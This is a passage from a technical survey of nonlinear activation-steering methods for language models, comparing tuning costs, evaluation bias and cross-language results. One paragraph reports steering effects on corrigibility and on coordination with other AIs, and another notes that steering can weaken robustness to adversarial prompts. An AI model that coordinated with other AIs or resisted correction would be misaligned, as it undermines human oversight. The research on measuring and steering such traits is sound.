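and the second bracket is at most L times as long as the first. The displacement therefore stays within arcsin L of v, which is 30° when L = 0.5. One block can't reverse the push for some inputs, as the questions on which steering backfires may require. A coupling layer has a similar restriction if v lies in the half that it changes, since multiplying by exp(−s) never changes a sign. Stacking layers relaxes both restrictions.

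INNSteer (Nguyen and Le) trains a small invertible network to produce codes in which a fixed vector can control the behaviour more easily. They report that, across several model families, sizes and traits, it controls behaviour better than linear methods, other nonlinear methods, and transport-based methods, which learn to move one group's distribution of activations onto another's. They also report that fluency was largely unaffected. The abstract gives no figures for either result, so readers can't tell from it whether the gains are large enough to justify training a network. Independent evidence is also scarce. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including ODESteer and FLAS, but not INNSteer or Curveball.

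*UniSteer* (2026) changes the mapping rather than the transformed activation. It runs a learned flow backwards from an activation towards the flow's starting state, then forwards again under a new written description of the behaviour, so one network can steer many behaviours.

### Choosing between exact and approximate inverses

An exact inverse preserves all the information in an activation, including what 20 components would miss. But it also maps back codes that no real activation has. With the parabola map, adding (10, 0) to the code of (1, 1) and mapping back gives (11, 121), which is on the curve but far from the data. Curveball's weighted average can't produce such an extreme reconstruction, but it can produce an unnatural one, since the average of two activations on opposite sides of a circle lies near the centre. An engineer using an exact inverse should therefore limit the steering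 strength, for example by rejecting codes outside the range seen in training.

Exactness also depends on numerical precision, because rounding errors can build up over many layers, especially in 16-bit formats. Running φ in 32-bit precision helps. Another remedy is to use Curveball's residual and add φ⁻¹(φ(a) + αv) − φ⁻¹(φ(a)) to the original activation. This guarantees that α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, but it requires a second decoding.

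### Separable codes can still steer badly

A more basic objection is that a flexible φ can separate almost any two groups, whether or not the language model distinguishes them. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. Such a map could therefore separate training activations even if they were labeled at random.

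The four-point example shows why this matters for steering. The wanted points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unwanted points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If p = (x + y)/2 and q = (x − y)/2, the second coordinate of the code (p, q + 2p²) is 2 for both wanted points, 1 for (1, −1), and −1 for (−1, 1), so a threshold of 1.5 on that coordinate separates the two groups.

The difference between the average codes is (0, 2). Adding it to each unwanted point's code and decoding moves (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is the other unwanted point, and (1, −1) to (3, −3). The classifier labels (3, −3) as wanted, even though its coordinates are further apart than those of (1, −1). A different φ could correct both unwanted points, but separating the two classes is not enough to select that map over this one.

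Training on the model's behaviour, as Kim does, tests the edit better but doesn't fully answer the objection. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of coordinate swap, which researchers use to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if φ can be any invertible map. In one experiment, the algorithm chose which of two names should complete a sentence. The swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in untrained language models with random weights. A successful swap can therefore reflect what φ has learned rather than what the model represents.

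For someone who only wants to control behaviour, the best reply is that φ doesn't need to reveal the model's own features. The edit works if it produces the wanted text on new prompts without serious side effects. But φ is then just another trained component, so a fair test compares it with LoRA or FLAS, given the same data and a similar number of parameters, and not only with the difference in means.

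Supporting a claim about the model's own features requires limiting φ and running control experiments. Curveball partly guards against φ learning the labels, because kernel PCA never uses them and they determine only the direction ẑ within 20 coordinates. For a trained φ, an engineer can repeat the training with shuffled labels and with a randomly initialised copy of the model. If either version does nearly as well on new examples, the result probably comes mostly from φ rather than from the model's features. The size of the map is also informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model learned.

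Kim offers partial evidence of this kind. In a test on refusals, the learned map worked best in the middle layers and was largely ineffective in early ones. A map flexible enough to work anywhere shouldn't show this pattern, and Sutter and colleagues found that differences between layers disappeared when they used more powerful maps. But the pattern might also arise because early layers are harder to train on.

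Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear features are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a variable in its computation. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Both claims can be true, because an activation can contain information that later layers never use.

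Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose a more direct test. They move activations along paths defined by different geometries and check which paths produce behaviour close to the model's natural behaviour. In the weekday example, moving around the circle from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday. A straight line between them cuts through the circle, where there are no weekdays.

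## Setting hyperparameters and measuring how much they matter

An engineer using a difference-in-means vector mainly chooses the layer and the strength. Nonlinear edits have more settings, and many of these edits also depend on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data.

| Edit | Settings besides layer and strength | Depends on a seed? |
|---|---|---|
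| Difference in means | token positions | No |
| CLAS | source of the direction, learning rate | Slightly |
| Spherical Steering | gate threshold β, gate sharpness κ | No |
| HPR | number of layers, size of the angle network, learning rate, epochs | Yes |
| K-Steering | size of the classifier, learning rate, number of steps | Yes |
| Gaussian kernel | kernel width σ, number of reference points, number of steps | Only if approximated |
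| ODESteer | number of random features, integration steps | Yes |
| FLAS | network size, learning rate, number of steps, range of T in training | Yes |
| Curveball | polynomial degree, offset γ, number of components, decoder width | No |
| Invertible network | number of layers, limit L on each block, learning rate | Yes |

An engineer can change the strength, gate threshold or number of steps of most edits without retraining, but changing the learning rate, network size or seed requires another training run.

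### Putting strengths on one scale

The same strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activation norms vary with depth and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore uses a relative strength r and a unit vector v:

f(a) = a + r‖a‖v.

With r = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. If v is perpendicular to a, the addition rotates the activation by arctan r, which is about 27° for r = 0.5 and 45° for r = 1, the largest value in the paper's search. These angles allow a rough comparison between additions and rotations.

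Comparisons at "matched strength" often match strength across only some of the methods. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) puts the rotation methods on a common scale of angles from 0° to 180°, but varies the strength of plain addition from −10 to 10 in raw units. A more reliable comparison plots the steering score against measurements of how much each edit changes held-out activations, such as the average angle it turns them and the distance it moves them.

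### An order for tuning

There is rarely enough compute to test every combination of hyperparameters, so it makes sense to start with choices that need no training and leave those that multiply the compute required until late.

1. Choose the score, and decide how much lost ability rules a setting out. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. Fixing such a limit in advance stops the engineer from relaxing it for a favourite method.

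2. Scan the layers with a fixed vector. The Jungian study varied the strength from −1 to 1 after each layer and kept the layer with the largest gap between the highest and lowest effect. It then tried finer steps of strength at that layer. The best layer can depend on the method, however. *COLD-Steer* (2026), which imitates the effect of one training step on a few examples, usually worked best at the last layer in one version and at a middle layer in its kernel version. Keeping two or three layers for the next stage is safer than keeping one.

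3. Tune the training at those layers, beginning with the learning rate. The loss on held-out activations reveals runs that diverge before anyone generates text. Network size can stay at its published value until training is stable. For a Gaussian kernel, the median distance between examples is a reasonable starting width.

4. Tune the gate threshold and the strength together, because a gate that opens for fewer activations often tolerates a stronger edit.

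5. Vary the number of layers and steps, and retune the strength each time. Five edits at a given strength change the model more than one does.

6. Fix all the settings, retrain with new seeds and run the test set once.

### How many layers and tokens to edit

Pham and Nguyen ranked the layers by probe accuracy and varied how many of the top-ranked layers HPR edited. Editing five layers gave the best multiple-choice accuracy on all three models. Accuracy fell as they edited more, and on Mistral it dropped below that of the unedited model. A small drop was enough for this, because editing five layers had given Mistral only three more correct answers.

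They attribute the decline partly to accumulated errors from imperfect probes. For example, if each gate wrongly opens for 10% of wanted activations, and the gates err independently, five gates edit 41% of those activations at least once and ten gates edit 65%.

HPR's training may add to the problem. Pham and Nguyen trained every probe and angle network on activations from the unedited model, but at run time those in later layers receive activations that earlier edits have changed. Training them layer by layer, with the earlier edits applied, would remove this mismatch.

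They don't state whether the layer comparison used the validation questions or the test questions. With 41 validation questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 8 points, which is too large to separate neighbouring layer counts. If they used the test questions to choose five layers, HPR's main results are slightly too favourable.

Adding layers can still be a useful way to control steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that rescales the keys used by attention. Raising the scaling factor produced almost the full effect immediately, while adding layers increased the effect smoothly. That experiment measured how far the model's internal states moved, so it doesn't show how many layers produce the best text.

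The choice of which tokens to edit can matter even more. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained steering vectors to bring a given concept into a model's answers, and compared editing every token with editing four prompt tokens. On a small arithmetic benchmark, the unedited Qwen2.5-32B scored 97.0%. Editing every token lowered this to 6.6%, and editing four lowered it to 78.2%. The four-token edit also steered better on these long prompts, scoring 1.04 out of 2, compared with 0.75 for editing every token. On two smaller Gemma models, the four-token edit preserved more arithmetic ability but steered less.

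### Replacing a kernel with an approximation

Abdullaev and colleagues tested a change that looks like a mere implementation detail. Their exact kernel score compares an activation with every stored example. The approximation compares it with 64 examples chosen at random, z₁ to z₆₄:

s(a) = Σ cᵢ k(a, zᵢ).

All the stored examples still help determine the weights cᵢ, but the edit needs only 64 comparisons per activation.

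With a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour, the approximation raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 43.45% to 51.80%, and of coordination with other AIs from 40.19% to 42.18%. It lowered the preference for immediate reward from 58.48% to 55.26% and hallucination from 55.01% to 54.13%. The scores with the approximation are averages over three random choices of the 64 examples, with standard deviations of at most 1.9 points. In the same paper's refusal test, the approximation lost most of the exact kernel's effect on two of three models.

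The gain on corrigibility, more than 8 points, is almost as large as the exact kernel's lead over a fixed vector on that behaviour. So an implementation detail changed the score nearly as much as the choice of method did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approximation, because each version used the layer and strength that did best on its own validation run.

All four scores also moved closer to 50%. This fits the earlier suspicion that kernel steering works partly by disrupting the model's preference between two answers, so the higher corrigibility score is weaker evidence of an improvement.

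*COLD-Steer* found that the simplest kernel, which gives every example equal weight, beat the more elaborate ones in most cases. It suggests that the others add noise by estimating the weights poorly.

### Learning the strength along with the direction

Steering vectors can also be hard to tune, especially when gradient descent finds the direction. Bao and colleagues studied training that adjusts both the direction v and the strength α, which they call the steering factor.

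They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients. One step therefore changes α by about its learning rate, η_α, and each coordinate of v by about η_v, almost regardless of how large the raw gradients are. The edit αv changes by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv).

Bao and colleagues ask how to keep the coordinates of all three terms at a stable size as the number of coordinates, n, grows. The last term has size η_α η_v, so the product of the two learning rates must not depend on n, and if one rate is higher, the other must be proportionally lower. The starting values of α and v also must not grow faster with n than their learning rates do.

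These conditions allow many choices. Bao and colleagues draw each coordinate of v from a normal distribution with variance λ/n, start α at β√n, and scale η_v with 1/√n and η_α with √n. With n = 4,096 and λ = β = 1, v has a length of about 1 and α starts at 64. The coordinates of αv then have a typical size of 1, whatever the model's width. If α started at 1, they would be 64 times smaller.

Clamping, which replaces the activation's component along v with a fixed value, follows the same scaling rules as addition in theory and performed about the same in practice. Bao and colleagues recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation.

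How training handled the steering strength mattered far more. The table gives average scores out of 2 for expressing a concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. All the learned vectors were trained with the standard next-token loss.

| Vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained with α = 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
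| Trained with α drawn at random from a list | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| α and v trained together | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Trained together, editing four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

In the first three rows, a search after training set the strength of each vector. Even with this search, vectors trained with α = 1 hardly worked, while drawing α at random during training raised the score on the smaller Gemma model roughly ninefold. The Gemma scores in these rows come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gaps.

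Learning α together with v helped less when the training loss was better. With a loss that taught the model to prefer a response with the concept over one without it, joint learning raised the score from 0.756 to 0.769 on the smaller Gemma model and lowered it from 0.892 to 0.886 on the larger one.

The theory predicts how β, λ and the learning rates should change with width, but not their best values. Bao and colleagues searched for these and found the best results with β above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v. They used the same η_v, 0.04, on all three models, although Qwen's activations are more than twice as wide as the smallest Gemma's. Their results therefore support large starting strengths but don't test the predicted change with width.

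Joint learning moves the tuning to an earlier stage. Bao and colleagues estimate that it needs up to 768 extra runs at the start but then avoids a search over 14 strengths for every vector, so it saves runs overall after about 55 vectors. This estimate treats all runs as equal, although each of the 768 trains a new vector, while the 14 trials reuse a finished one. At 1.5 minutes per run on the smaller Gemma model, the 768 runs would take about 19 hours. Joint learning therefore probably needs more than 55 vectors to save time, unless the engineer searches fewer combinations.

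### A learned rotation that often fails to train

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, gives an unusually full account of unsuccessful training. The method steers honesty by rotating the directions that a weight matrix responds to. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which describes the main part of a matrix W as input directions V, stretch factors S and output directions U. The edited matrix is

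W(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + remainder,

where training determines the change in the stretch factors, ΔS, and the rotation R. Setting α to 1 should steer towards honesty and −1 away from it, or the reverse, depending on the seed. The rotation comes from a matrix A whose transpose is −A:

R(α) = (I − αA/2)(I + αA/2)⁻¹.

With this formula, R(−α) undoes R(α). In a plane where the off-diagonal entries of A are t and −t, the rotation angle is 2 arctan(αt/2), so t = 2 and α = 1 give a quarter turn. For a fixed α, the edited matrix is the same for every input, so the edit acts linearly on the matrix's output, and its training problems don't come from a gate or other nonlinearity in the edit.

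Clark trained the rotation on 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in the words "honest" and "dishonest", and tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score, Steering F1, rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip the wrong way or when unrelated answers change. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for prompts written by a language model and 4.5 for simple prompts. It also changed 47% of the answers to control questions, such as those about colour preference, so its effect was not specific to honesty.

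Many alternative set-ups failed:

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in means or principal components | almost no effect |
| Losses that train activations to match a preferred answer | output collapsed |
| Projection onto fixed singular directions, with no learning | 89% worse |
| Changing the stretch factors but not rotating | some improvement |
| LoRA and five related methods | learned nothing useful or exploited the loss |
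| Choosing layers or directions by their gradients | no gain, or ran out of memory |

Clark concludes that LoRA's failure is inherent to methods that change weights. But AntiPaSTO also changes weights, so the explanation must be narrower. The cause could be LoRA's particular form, or a loss that suits rotations better.

In an ablation of AntiPaSTO, the full method scored 21.4, with a standard deviation of 5.5 over three seeds. The score fell to 0.2 without the rotation, to 1.8 with randomly chosen singular directions, and to 5.2 without a limit on how far next-token probabilities could move. Removing a constraint that makes α = 1 and α = −1 push answers in opposite directions lowered the score only to 17.5, which is within the variation between seeds.

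Yet the same constraint could ruin training if applied too early. Clark kept it off for the first half of training, and without this delay the score fell from about 15 to below 1. An experiment that only removed components would have missed this, because removing the constraint makes it seem unimportant.

The full method scores 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B in one table and 21.4 in another. Clark doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the measured effect of removing some of the components.

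The random seed also affected conclusions about the models. Across 500 runs, Clark examined whether steering in one direction was harder than in the other. The result was the same across seeds for only 8% of questions. Someone who trained only once could easily mistake an effect of the random initialisation for a model's resistance to dishonesty.

The default settings worked on models with up to 4 billion parameters but often failed on larger ones. After a limited search, the best runs scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B and 25.7 on Qwen3-14B, but most random starts failed, and the same settings could succeed or fail depending on the seed. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 9.4, below simple prompting, which scored 19.9. The scores for the larger models are best-case results, so an engineer should expect less from a single run.

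### A tuning budget

Suppose an engineer wants to try a trained edit with an adjustable strength at each of 5 layers, with 3 learning rates and 3 seeds. Each combination needs its own network, so there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 training runs. Testing each network at 8 strengths takes 45 × 8 = 360 evaluations. A difference-in-means vector has no learning rate or seed, so testing one at the same layers and strengths takes only 5 × 8 = 40 evaluations.

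If each evaluation generates 200 responses, the trained edit needs 72,000 responses and the fixed vector 8,000. For a method like HPR, which trains small networks on stored activations, generating and judging the responses may take more compute than the training.

Searching in stages takes much less compute. The 40 evaluations of the fixed vector identify the two best layers and also provide the baseline. Testing three learning rates at each of those layers, with one seed each, takes 6 training runs and 48 evaluations. Retraining the best setting with three new seeds adds 3 runs and 3 evaluations. The total is 9 runs and 91 evaluations, about a quarter of the full search. However, this approach is risky because one seed per learning rate isn't enough for a method whose results vary as much as AntiPaSTO's.

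The engineer should average results over seeds rather than pick the best one, unless picking the best of several runs is part of the method. In that case, the engineer should give the baseline the same number of runs.

### Why the best of 40 settings looks too good

Trying more settings also raises the best validation score by chance. Suppose 40 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 50 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will appear to score about 65%, 15 points too high.

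With 360 settings, the expected error is about 20 points. The trained edit would appear to score 5 points higher than the fixed vector even if neither had any effect.

In practice, the bias is smaller because the scores of different settings are correlated. All settings are tested on the same questions, and two similar strengths usually produce the same answers. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, so the bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between settings. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces 15 points to about 7. Real differences between settings reduce it further, since a much better setting would score highest without a lucky error.

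A separate test set removes this bias from the final score, but it doesn't improve a poor choice of setting. Abdullaev and colleagues, for example, tried 88 strengths at each of two layers, or 176 settings, on only 50 validation questions per behaviour. Their scores on separate test questions avoid the bias, but the strengths they chose may have done best in validation partly by luck. Using more validation questions reduces this risk, as does choosing a strength from the middle of a range that works well instead of an isolated peak.

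### Are nonlinear edits more sensitive?

The claim that nonlinear methods are more sensitive means both that they have more settings to search and that their results change more when a setting is slightly wrong. The first part is true of most methods in the table at the start of this section, but the evidence for the second is limited.

In the most direct comparison, Dalili and colleagues varied the strength T of ODESteer, the difference in means, ITI and a fourth method. On Mistral and Llama 3.1, a larger T sharply reduced ODESteer's win rate on UltraFeedback, a test of helpfulness. The win rate for the difference in means was more stable and often improved, while ITI's changed gradually. In ODESteer's case, this supports the claim that nonlinear steering is sensitive to hyperparameters. However, the values of T came from the ranges published for ODESteer, with T = 1 added, and the same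 T may not produce equally large edits in every method.

Fixed vectors can also be fragile. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe current practice as ad hoc tuning that can give brittle results, with weak steering having little effect and strong steering harming performance. For example, ITI makes models less fluent at high strengths. Bao and colleagues call steering vectors "highly sensitive to hyperparameters", and their vectors trained with α = 1 failed almost completely.

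Some elaborate edits, such as CLAS, remove the need to search over strengths. *COLD-Steer* rescaled the edits in its experiments and then found that a strength of 1 worked best for every method tested. Sensitivity therefore depends on how an edit's strength is defined as well as on whether the edit is linear.

Comparisons with equal tuning budgets are rare. For methods without a comparable strength setting, Dalili and colleagues used the values from the original papers. Clark did more than 2,400 training runs on small models, while the fixed vector in the main comparison changed none of the answers on Gemma-3-1B. A strength that was too low could explain this, so the result is weak evidence that fixed vectors can't steer honesty.

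Abdullaev and colleagues come closest to an equal tuning budget, because they tried the same 88 strengths for the fixed vector and the exact kernel. But the two methods measure strength in different units, and the kernel got a finer search around its best values. Where the fixed vector had a large effect, its best strengths were between 2.5 and 5, and the values tried in that range were mostly 0.25 apart, or 5% to 10% of the strength. The kernel's best strengths were between 250 and 435, and many of the values tried there were only 5 apart, or a little over 1%.

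A better test would evaluate the same number of settings for every method, for example 40. The experimenter would draw the settings at random from ranges fixed in advance, select the one with the best validation score and record its test score. Repeating the draw many times would give the average test score an engineer could expect from 40 evaluations. Repeating the procedure with 10 and 160 evaluations would show whether a nonlinear edit outperforms the other methods only after a long search.

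### What to report

A reader can judge a steering result's sensitivity only if the report includes:

- the full range of every setting tried, and the number of training runs and evaluations for each method, including the baselines
- the number of validation and test items, and which of them determined each choice
- the layers, the token positions, and the strength relative to the activation norm or as an average angle
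- the mean and spread over seeds, with failed runs counted
- curves of the steering score and at least one side effect against strength, including values on both sides of the chosen one
- the number of training examples, since the best settings may change with it
- the exact configuration file. Clark's paper gives the maximum rotation angle as 60° in one passage and 90° in another, and only the code can settle which value produced the results.

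## Testing with less data, new prompts and other models

Careful tuning shows that an edit works on one model, with one kind of prompt and one set of training examples. The broadest test beyond those conditions is SteerScope, a suite Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It compares 23 methods on 15 metrics, using the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but does not include HPR, Curveball or INNSteer.

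### How SteerScope scores an edit

The suite covers 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples in 72 pairs, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. Full fine-tuning used only 20 concepts to save compute.

Efficacy is the degree to which a steered response expresses the concept. GPT-4o-mini rates this from 0 to 2 (C), and also rates the response's relevance to the instruction (I) and its fluency (F). An overall score combines the three ratings:

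O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0.

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. In an earlier check of the same judge prompts, the judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore not very reliable, though it is about as reliable as a single person.

Eleven metrics measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the eleven results into a composite score. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale. The composite can be low despite serious damage, because a fall in fluency from 2 to 1 adds only 0.045, and an improvement on another metric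 can cancel it.

The remaining three metrics are sample efficiency, sample sensitivity and retention in other languages.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

The main baseline, Prompt Steering, adds an instruction to the user's request. A language model writes one instruction for each concept. On both Gemma models, any activation edit that made the model express the concepts more strongly than this baseline did also had a larger composite side effect.

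Yang and colleagues checked whether this result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and, for each set, looked for an edit that beat prompting on both measures. Prompting remained unbeaten in at least 99.8% of draws when every set of weights was equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few side effects, prompting remained unbeaten in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

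Some edits steer more strongly than prompting. The best is A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and a gate that varies the strength with the activation. It is trained with the same instructions as Prompt Steering, to imitate a prompt's effect. On English instructions, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting and 0.80 and 0.69 for LoRA. But A-PSR's composite side effects, 0.11 and 0.12, were larger than prompting's.

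The task also suits prompting unusually well, because a prompt can directly ask a model to mention a concept, and the training examples were written by a model given such a request. Steering is more likely to beat prompting when a behaviour is hard to request. In Clark's honesty test, for example, a learned rotation beat prompting on Gemma-3-1B but not on Llama-3.1-8B.

*VERS* (2026) reports that steering and prompting were more evenly matched. Its method shortens a model's reasoning by adding a fixed direction to the activations at paragraph breaks. To find this direction, the researchers use an autoencoder that describes activations in words. They edit doubt out of the descriptions, convert them back into activations and average the changes. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, steering cut Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and its accuracy by 0.8 points. A prompt asking for concise answers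 cut output by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy. On the 322 questions that the model didn't reliably solve, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering left it about the same.

### Training matters more than nonlinearity

In SteerScope, learned edits tended to balance efficacy and side effects better than edits computed from activation averages or existing features. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on the task provides feedback about the resulting behaviour, which averaging activations doesn't.

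Nonlinearity predicts the results much less well. A-PSR, whose strength depends on the activation, does best, but LoReFT comes close with a learned edit that is affine in the activation. The nonlinear methods ODESteer and Spherical Steering barely work, with overall gains between 0.02 and 0.05 on English instructions. On the 9B model, Spherical Steering gained 0.022, less than the 0.027 gained by a control vector built from randomly assigned labels.

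These low scores don't contradict the two methods' earlier gains in truthfulness, because the task and settings were different. Yang and colleagues varied how far Spherical Steering turned an activation but kept its gate threshold at 0.1, although You and colleagues recommend tuning both. Yang and colleagues also made every single-layer edit at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model. FLAS was trained on far fewer concepts than Jin and colleagues used, so SteerScope may underestimate it as well.

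### When there are fewer examples

Sample efficiency is the share of a method's full gain that remains with fewer training examples:

E(n) = 100% × (gain with n examples) / (gain with 144 examples).

Yang and colleagues tested 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept. On the 9B model, HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a written description, and the difference in means kept a relatively large share of their performance with only a few examples. A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed more examples. HyperSteer has an advantage because it starts from a network already trained for the same language model. The researchers kept the steering strength they had chosen with all 144 examples, so some of the losses may come from an unsuitable strength.

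Sample sensitivity measures how much a method's gain varies with the choice of training examples. Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept, with the same starting weights each time. They calculated the standard deviation of the five overall gains for each concept, then averaged these over 50 concepts. The table gives the mean gain and sensitivity on the 2B model, and the mean gain on the 9B model.

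| Method | What it does | Gain, 2B | Sensitivity, 2B | Gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | instruction written for each concept | 0.785 | 0 | 1.062 |
| A-PSR | learned directions and gates, all layers | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.914 |
| Simple Prompt Steering | one fixed instruction template | 0.620 | 0 | 1.061 |
| LoReFT | learned affine edit | 0.534 | 0.124 | 0.587 |
| LoRA | small changes to weights | 0.392 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
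| SFT | full fine-tuning, 20 concepts | 0.375 | 0.161 | 0.320 |
| HyperSteer | vector generated from a description | 0.251 | 0.092 | 0.714 |
| RePS | edit trained on preferences | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.583 |
| S-PSR | A-PSR at one layer | 0.128 | 0.080 | 0.469 |
| ReFT-r1 | learned rank-one edit | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.233 |
| SSV | vector trained on text | 0.067 | 0.062 | −0.001 |
| FLAS | learned path in three steps | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.171 |
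| SAE | existing autoencoder feature | 0.027 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Difference in means | fixed vector | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| SAE-A | autoencoder feature chosen using labels | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| PCA | main direction of variation | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Linear probe | classifier weights as a vector | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.142 |
| LAT | main direction of the pair differences | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
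| Spherical Steering | gated rotation | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| ODESteer | ten gradient steps | −0.003 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| HiDRA | vector in a higher-dimensional space | −0.004 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| StepODESteer | one gradient step | −0.006 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Random control | vector from random labels | −0.017 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| AUSteer | adaptive edits to selected components | −0.017 | 0.027 | 0.000 |

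Low sensitivity is useful only if the method also produces a real gain. ODESteer is almost exactly as sensitive as the random control, but neither has a meaningful effect on the 2B model. A-PSR varies more in absolute terms, but its sensitivity is only 19% of its mean gain, compared with 92% for FLAS. For the difference in means, the sensitivity is larger than the gain.

The zeros for the two prompting methods follow from the design, since neither learns from the examples. The test doesn't measure how results could still vary with the wording of an instruction.

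These gains can be compared only roughly with those from all 144 examples, because the two tests used different prompts and sampling. With less data, the gain on the 9B model falls from 0.35 to 0.21 for the difference in means, from 0.85 to 0.17 for FLAS and from 0.69 to 0.09 for LoRA. But on the 2B model, the gain for the difference in means falls from 0.22 to 0.03, so a simple vector isn't always reliable when data are scarce.

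### When the prompts change

To test new prompts, Yang and colleagues gave the steered models matching instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average overall gain in the other four languages divided by the gain in English. Each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language, so a model's weaker Korean, for instance, doesn't count against the steering.

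| Method | English gain, 2B | Gain in other languages, 2B | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

ODESteer and Spherical Steering have no retention scores because Yang and colleagues leave out methods with an English gain below 0.1, where the ratio would be unstable. Methods above that limit can still have high retention when their edits are weak. On the 9B model, the linear probe has the highest retention, 1.23, but its gain is only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages.

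The difference in means and FLAS have similar retention on the 2B model for different reasons. With the difference in means, the gain in concept expression was the same in other languages (0.31), but the loss of relevance and fluency roughly doubled. With FLAS, the gain in concept expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47. A gentler edit might help the difference in means, but FLAS needs an edit that can detect the relevant situation in other languages. Among the 13 methods with retention scores on the 2B model, it was more common for the steering effect to mostly persist while the side effects grew.

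*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) also finds that directions estimated in different languages share components that work across those languages. This is encouraging because figurative expressions depend heavily on the language.

A new dataset in the same language is an easier test. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steers a model towards either its own memory or a supplied document when the two disagree. The researchers chose the direction and strengths on one dataset, then applied them unchanged to four others. On Mistral-7B, accuracy rose in all eight tests, by 10.6 to 18.0 points for answers from memory and by 1.8 to 21.2 points for answers from the document. The model was already 92.9% accurate in the test with the 1.8-point gain.

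Testing only on ordinary prompts can also miss a loss of safety. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering methods can make a model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts even when they pass standard checks of efficacy and general ability.

### Three meanings of "works on other models"

A claim that a method generalises across models can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

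| Claim | Train again on the new model? | Search for new settings? |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe works | Yes | Yes |
| The hyperparameters carry over | Yes | No |
| The trained edit carries over | No | Sometimes, for the strength |

Most research on nonlinear steering tests whether a training method works when repeated on each model, without testing whether a trained transformation works on another model. HPR, K-Steering, Curveball, ODESteer and FLAS all learn from the activations of a particular model. INNSteer's invertible network also has a fixed number of inputs, so a network built for 4,096 coordinates can't accept an activation with 2,048. Success on several models therefore shows that the training can be repeated, although HPR's uneven gains show that repeating it isn't guaranteed to work.

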